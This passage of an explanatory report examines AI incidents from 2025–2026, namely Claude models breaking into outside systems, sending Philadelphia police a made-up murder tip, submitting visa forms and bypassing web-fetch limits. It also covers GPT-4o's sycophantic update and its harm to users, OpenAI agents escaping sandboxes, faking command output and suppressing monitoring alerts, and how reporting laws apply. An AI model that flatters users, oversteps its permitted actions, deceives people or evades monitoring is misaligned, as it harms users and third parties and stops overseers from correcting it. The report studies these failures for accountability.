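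Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents". This is a fair reading of the dates, since Anthropic's systems had missed the April break-in for three months and the January one for longer.

Casar also asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, and he says Anthropic did not fully answer this on 24 August. A week after his second letter, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. It had found the overlooked records some time in August, so it may or may not have known about the January break-in when it replied to him. If it did know, leaving the question open was a serious omission. Its post of 31 August also mentions only the three incidents from July and the one at the UK institute.

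The September report answered some of the other questions. Casar had asked how a model had tried to obtain money. According to the report, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. The report also gave the results of the experiments that Anthropic had mentioned in its reply to Casar.

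Anthropic also published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident with the September report. In July it had promised to release the record within a week, but it took nearly six weeks. The record is long, covering 1,881 actions by the model, and Anthropic had to remove details that could identify the victims. Still, Casar had a point when he wrote that nobody outside the company could test its claims about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

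### METR's terms

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators.

These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI, which chose a period that left out the events of May. METR's questions there did not cover what employees had seen or decided. At Anthropic, METR can in principle ask staff what they noticed before 23 July, which is what Casar wanted to know.

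The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, until about early November if it began when Anthropic announced it, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. Casar asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

METR's involvement helped before any investigation began, because Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing records for METR. OpenAI supplied a much broader set of records after METR pointed out gaps in the first. Both companies had already searched their own files, and they searched again because an outsider was going to read the records.

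### A false tip about a murder

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic sells to businesses and developers, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the opening of the message: "I may have information regarding this case." The model then claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a particular street.

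The street was real, and the model had copied it from the page about the case. The model invented the sighting, and the page contained no description for anyone to match, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, drawing on Anthropic's report. The model left the name and contact details blank.

Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, which was not a cybersecurity test. This time the page was about a murder. The model's instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

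Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That is plausible, given what the model had been asked to do, but a detective reading the tip could not have known it was an example.

The tip never reached a detective because the police system marked the notification email as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips. Anyone who had read it would have had no one to call back. The tip would probably have wasted only a few hours, though a false sighting in a murder case could in principle have sent investigators after the wrong person.

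### Nine days before the police knew

Neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until 28 September, when the company found it in its test logs. Novaknown takes that date from the Philadelphia television station 6abc. It is supported by the police statement, according to which Anthropic shut down the automated test that day and added a new check for future ones. Anthropic had begun its review in July with the cybersecurity tests and then moved on to tests it thought less risky, so it reached this one late.

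The July search could not have found the tip because it covered only cybersecurity tests. In August Anthropic also checked recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from the sandbox. That check did not cover the tip either, because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and had not escaped. Anthropic had sent it to live websites on purpose. The September search was broad enough in principle, but either it did not include this run or Claude did not rate a false tip as serious as a break-in.

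Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. It also said it would publish a report that Friday, 9 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Officers met Anthropic on 8 October, then found the submission in their records and the email still in the spam folder.

The police called the delay "unacceptable". They objected that a machine had presented an invented story as a tip from someone who knew about a killing, and reminded the company that "unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, wrote that the police had gone uninformed for months. That is right from the police's side, because 81 days had passed since the tip, but for 72 of those days Anthropic did not know about it either.

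The remaining nine days are harder to explain. Anthropic says it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". Novaknown objects that the review was evidently far enough along on 28 September for the company to shut down the test. The objection is a good one, because Anthropic could have told the police that a tip in their files was false before working out why the model acted as it did, which may take a week. In July, Anthropic had waited only until the next working day to contact the organisations its models had broken into, while its investigation was still at an early stage.

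| What happened | When | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) broke into outside systems | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Three other models broke into three organisations | from April | 24 July | from 27 July | 30 July |
| Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

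The dates suggest that Anthropic moved fastest on the harm it took most seriously. Those priorities are sensible, but the police might not have considered their case minor.

### Visa forms and the end of live internet access

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

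Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are stronger for the server than for the tip form, which had no weakness to expose. The Philadelphia police identified themselves on the day of the report. They could do so because Anthropic had told them two days earlier, which gave them time to find the tip and check what had happened to it.

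Novaknown, relaying a New York Times report, identifies the State Department as another organization involved. It says that Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a department form, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. In a related test, Anthropic had told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page.

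In August, Anthropic was still letting models act on live government websites in tests it regarded as low-risk, with instructions that left gaps. By then it had found the break-ins, paused its cybersecurity tests and begun to rewrite its rules for outside testers, but these changes covered only the kind of test that had gone wrong. The rules required every set of instructions to list what a model may and may not touch.

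Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works round a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company was changing its training to make this less likely. Persistence describes the shortened links and the data behind a fee well, but not the tip. Nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5 on the police website, and it broke an explicit instruction only if a false murder tip counts as "destructive".

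Anthropic described the impact of all these actions as minimal. Novaknown points out that this was true of the tip because of a spam filter in Philadelphia, which Anthropic did not control. Anthropic also considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, which is reasonable.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This would have prevented both the tip and the visa applications, but it makes the tests less realistic. It does not cover employees' everyday work with Claude, where some of the October cases arose, so Anthropic still depends on its monitors to detect when a model oversteps there.

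## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and harm to users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT affected people directly, whereas the AI models under test in the 2026 break-ins damaged computer systems. On 24 and 25 April the company released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that praised and agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published an explanation the next day, one of the fastest disclosures in these cases. But people had been sending the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, worrying messages about ChatGPT since March, and OpenAI was not yet checking conversations for signs of distress.

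### Trying a new version on some of the users

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes several checks the company runs before it releases a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. Automated tests score the model on maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff chat with it to see whether it feels right, which they call a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly assess whether a malicious user could get dangerous help and how the model answers questions about suicide or health.

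OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. It compares the two groups' usage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and looks at which answer people prefer when they see two side by side.

Internet companies run such tests all the time. If a company assigns users at random, the tests are a good way to find out what a change does, but only for the outcomes the company decides to measure.

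OpenAI's description doesn't mention telling these users about the test or asking their permission. Someone who sees two answers side by side can guess that the company wants an opinion, but the others just see ChatGPT. In the same post, OpenAI proposed an extra "opt-in" phase before some future launches, which suggests that the existing tests are not opt-in.

The hundreds of millions of users who then received the April update learned little more. OpenAI admitted that it had expected the effect to be subtle and so had not announced the change properly, and that its release notes did not give enough detail. Altman mentioned the update on X, but said only that it had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

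### How a flattering model passed its tests

AI researchers call excessive flattery and agreement sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode uses a definition from earlier research, which describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. The April update added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

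The update did well in the automated tests, and the users in the A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They reported that the company internally called the winning version HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

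Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a vague impression against good scores. It launched the update, and a week later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, fairly points out in OpenAI's defence that odd models are common, that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with one, and that relying on a feeling seems risky. But the good scores were less reliable than they looked, because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery was bound to do well. OpenAI later acknowledged that its testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". Hill and Valentino-DeVries also note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

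### Withdrawn in five days

Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When a user jokingly asked about a café that would serve soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

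The detection delay was therefore about two days, and OpenAI published its first account two days after that. OpenAI had help because anyone could see the flattery on their own screen and thousands of people could compare notes in public. The Porton Down veterans and the owners of the hacked servers had no such help.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". It did not mention the A/B test or the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called that post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a technical breakdown. The second post was also more open about the harm. The model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about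 mental health.

OpenAI volunteered that it had overruled its own testers, its most embarrassing fact, within three days of its first post. After the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, it took about five weeks to publish the comparable fact that staff had let a test continue after an alert. The comparison slightly favors the April posts, because an unpleasant chatbot personality was much less embarrassing than a cyberattack.

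### What reporters added

OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But in November 2025, The New York Times reported, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. A member of the team said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in general but made only a vaguer complaint in its formal feedback on HH. OpenAI did mention that it had been discussing sycophancy "for a while", but its readers would have thought that a few testers felt uneasy, when at least some of them could name the problem.

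The withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI made GG, a version from late March, the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and told them they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". But Altman wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go further back because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

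The most important new fact was that in March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders had received a burst of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails "got it on our radar". But the team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT was looking for fraud, foreign propaganda and child abuse material, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

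Some employees had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The reporters also counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The true number is probably higher because the reporters could count only the cases they found, and the count does not show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises.

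### Half a million users with signs of psychosis or mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimates how common such conversations are. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 per cent seem unusually attached to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

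These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many suicidal users would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. The estimates are also rough, because OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The conditions are so rare that wrongly flagging just one healthy user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 flags a week, most of the 560,000. The system must also miss people who are ill but never show it in what they type.

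The estimates also came from a period after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with delusions. They don't measure what happened during the five days in April or the rest of the spring.

The post gives more detail about how the models responded. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations for OpenAI found 39 per cent fewer bad answers about severe mental health problems from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and 52 per cent fewer about suicide. In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the October version behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 per cent of the time. The previous version of GPT-5, which was already supposed to be a safer replacement for GPT-4o, did so only 27 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models handled them badly, so the previous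 version did much better than 27 per cent in ordinary use.

OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests until seven months after the emails to Altman. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published with the estimates, describes these tests as new.

### Florida, eight more states, and what they can prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. After his parents sued OpenAI that August, the company also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five lawsuits over deaths.

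In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue, naming Altman personally as well as the company. Eight more followed with separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit from Texas. (California has sued too, but over the Hugging Face break-in.)

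The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) presents one side's case, and much of it still needs to be proved. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but lacks first-hand knowledge. It takes its account of Raine from his parents' lawsuit, and most of its account of OpenAI's internal quarrels from the press and from testimony in other cases. The complaint therefore adds little new evidence, although a court could later order OpenAI to hand over documents.

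Some of the facts are well established. OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts. Chat logs also record what ChatGPT wrote to particular people. One of them, Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern encryption. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the log that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent.

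Florida goes further, alleging that OpenAI designed the flattery to manipulate people into longer conversations, while OpenAI describes it as an unwanted side effect of training. The reporting supports something in between. OpenAI chose a version that brought people back more often, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, worried that the safer model was not connecting with users, circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted people to keep coming back, as most companies do, but not that it wanted to reinforce anyone's delusions.

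Florida also alleges that OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before a rival Google product in 2024. The state says Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Employees' remarks to the press support the claim that the process was rushed. More time may not have helped with flattery, since OpenAI still had no release test for it a year later.

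Two events linked to ChatGPT happened a week or more before the April update, which makes it hard to blame the update itself. Raine died on the day Altman gave an interview at the TED conference, a recording of which came out on 15 April. The gunman at Florida State University killed two people on 17 April, according to the Florida Attorney General, whose office has also opened a criminal investigation. Florida describes the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT in its complaint and blames GPT-4o as a whole, but it supports this by quoting OpenAI's admission about the April version. Altman's remark that more than one update had been too flattering would be better support.

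### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not immediately comment on the Florida suit, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, quotes OpenAI's reply to the eight states at length. The company wrote that "no system can be perfect" but that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and models adjusted for teenagers. It also wants states to regulate the whole industry instead of one company.

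OpenAI told Levy that children under 13 are not meant to use ChatGPT and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. But the lawsuits are about a small number of people who spent far longer, and an average doesn't show their use.

OpenAI introduced most of its protections after the harm had occurred. It added parental controls in September 2025 and a version for teenagers in August 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found experts who agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, though one of them, the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan, warned that it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

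### Why it is hard to prove what harmed one person

To blame ChatGPT for one person's breakdown, a court has to decide what would have happened without it. The person may already have been ill, and distress may lead people to use a chatbot more. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology faced the same problem in a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users were on average the worst off. But participants largely decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

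The evidence of harm to ChatGPT users is better than what the Porton Down veterans had when they tried to prove harm decades later. A chat log preserves every message and when it was sent, whereas many of the veterans could not find out what staff had given them. But a log shows only what the user typed about themselves, which can leave out their family, medicines and other troubles.

The states' consumer protection claims avoid part of this difficulty. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to his detriment, and a wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Florida can win this claim without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Its separate negligence claim requires it to prove that OpenAI's failures caused the harm.

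OpenAI could have learned much more about the average effect, because an A/B test is a controlled experiment. Suppose the flattering version had doubled the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania in a week, from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent. By the usual calculation, a test with about 34,000 people in each group would have had a four in five chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise of one tenth would take about 2.4 million people in each group, each less than half a per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. False alarms would increase the numbers needed. OpenAI has said only that its test group was small, and in April 2025 it was measuring whether people liked the new version but not its effect on their health.

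### Users compared with research volunteers

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that real-world use helps it "spot problems", and Altman said in the TED interview that the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are "relatively low". If releases are partly how OpenAI finds out what is dangerous, its users are doing some of the work of research volunteers. However, a full release is not formally a test, and ChatGPT's users are customers. No company asks its customers' permission for every change to its product. Most people who used the April version probably found it silly or pleasant and came to no harm.

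ChatGPT's users had less say in being experimented on than the men at Porton Down, who at least knew they were in an experiment. Users accept general terms of use, which Florida calls take-it-or-leave-it. They can stop using the chatbot whenever they like, but someone who doesn't know he has an experimental version can't ask for the ordinary one. By contrast, the 981 people in the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had signed up for research.

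Nobody screened ChatGPT's users, and the service is open to anyone over 13, including people who are seriously ill. Porton Down gave its volunteers a medical examination, at least in later decades, and they were mostly fit young men. Studies cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Mental health professionals told the two reporters that such people were among those most at risk from a chatbot that constantly agreed with them.

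The warning users did get was a small line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. That might lead someone to check a date or a recipe, but it was unlikely to make them suspect that the chatbot would agree with almost anything they believed. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts on its website, neither of which mentions a message to users inside ChatGPT. Such a message would have mattered most to people who still believed what the April version had told them, and they were probably the least likely to read a company blog.

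OpenAI can follow up with its users much more easily than Porton Down could with its veterans. The researchers who studied the veterans had no current addresses for them, whereas OpenAI can message users the next time they log in. It now searches conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents who have linked their account to a child's. Many users will dislike a company scanning their most private conversations, which is a good reason to limit what it looks for and who sees the results. A company can also ask people how they are, as OpenAI did in its own study, but neither of its posts in 2025 proposed asking the people who had used the April version.

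## What the law makes AI developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when and how much to disclose about what their models had done in 2026. Probably no law in force at the time required either company to report the break-in at Hugging Face or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. California's reporting law, SB 53, mostly applies once somebody has died or been injured. The EU's law applies to models on the market, and New York's had not yet taken effect. None of the three requires developers to tell the people harmed.

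### What SB 53 counts as an incident

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

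- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

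A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report.

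SB 53 covers models that are only used internally. Its definition of a frontier model doesn't require the model to be on sale, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The public sees almost none of this, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office will give the governor and legislature a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that publishing a report could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reasoning supports keeping the reports confidential, but it doesn't justify leaving out a duty to notify the victim.

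The state also has no routine way to find out whether a company has failed to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an American advocacy group, notes that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an early test of the law, a watchdog outside the government accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (February 2026).

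### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than SB 53. It would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model, a critical failure of its safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request, when the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten law keeps a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

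Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

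The European duty is weakest for internal tests. As The Next Web pointed out, it begins only when a developer places a model on the market. The Act also exempts research and testing before that point. This exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use, which does not fit an agent that has escaped from a sandbox well.

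| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Duty to tell those harmed | No | No | No |
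| Internal-only models | Covered, for a narrow list of harms | Covered, for a similar list | Mostly not covered |

### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face break-in

Nobody died or was hurt in the break-in, so SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The clause on catastrophic harm did not apply either, since nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion.

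It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". That is too broad, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. KQED describes an Anthropic test from April that fits the exclusion much better. A researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and it did. It would make little sense to require a company to report a model for escaping when a tester had asked it to.

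OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software through one particular flaw, but had not asked them to fool anyone there. METR found that some agents had faked the output of commands, and The Next Web reported that they evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI could still argue that a test of hacking is bound to provoke attempts to get around controls, and that nothing in the break-in showed a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

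The argument about risk is the better one, though a regulator might have rejected it. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack together for two and a half days without their developer noticing, which is at least some evidence that a much worse attack is possible. Politico reported that the break-in fell outside the disclosure rules, but *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office on a bill to amend SB 53, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold. The break-in was probably not reportable. But a developer makes this judgement in private, and if it decides not to report, the Office of Emergency Services may never know there was a question.

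OpenAI has since disclosed something closer to what the deception clause describes. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported early in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The exclusion for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI because the agents were in internal use, but the state would still have had to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

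Nearly all the agents ran on the internal-only model, which OpenAI never placed on the market, so their part in the attack was exempt under European law. The rest, a small minority, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI arguably had to report what those agents did to the AI Office. It learned of their involvement on 20 July, so the code would have given it until 25 July.

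From January, a New York regulator will probably face the same difficulty as California's. OpenAI would have found it harder to justify silence under the version of the law the legislature first passed, because the agents were plainly acting on their own and the controls on them had failed.

The length of the deadline also matters. If the law had required OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June, when staff found agents scanning its research network, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the break-in began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, giving officials 11 days before the break-in to ask why the test was still running.

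KQED notes that California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. That requirement could have applied to Hugging Face, which was hacked, but not to the company whose agents took the data.

### Applying them to the Philadelphia tip

The false murder tip was even further from what these laws cover. It injured nobody, and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below SB 53's computing threshold. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below that threshold. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale in Europe, but a tip that ended up in a spam folder is not serious harm under any of the Act's definitions. New York's rewritten law would not cover it either.

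A wider definition would not have helped the police much. The report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, up to 15 days later, when a detective in Philadelphia needed the information that afternoon. The police needed Anthropic to tell them that the tip was false, so a duty to notify the affected party, like the one in many data breach laws, would have been more useful to them than any of these reporting rules. It would also take a developer little effort to meet, since Anthropic knew which website its model had used.

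### Officials ask for what the law did not require

The attorneys general of 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face. Much of the existing law did not apply because OpenAI never released the experimental model involved, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" it and that it operated without adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, the states told OpenAI to preserve its documents weeks before Alabama sent its subpoena.

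California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also lists similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that have since come to light, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold health information.

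OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The 50 or more others may be trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it was told to avoid, but the public cannot tell without descriptions of them.

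Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The state says it received publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some incidents only in general terms (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems six months before OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI could answer the complaint about secrecy by publishing a list of the incidents.

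Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, but Bonta cites two much older laws on the front page of the complaint, one on unfair competition and the other on public nuisance. SB 53 was of little use to him if OpenAI had no duty to report. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could impose much more by counting violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and a judge to order changes in how it tests models.

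### What other developers disclosed

OpenAI disclosed a separate escape on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. A pre-release model had got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When KQED wrote about the attack that week, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar. KQED rightly warned that incidents could still have happened. Anthropic had only just found its own break-ins and had not yet published them.

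The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Meta, which had at first been silent, disclosed a breakout of its own within days, as Anthropic had. The three companies' disclosures were voluntary, but they came in the same few weeks, after one of the companies had attacked a victim who went public. It is hard to know whether any of the three would have disclosed anything without that publicity.

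### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

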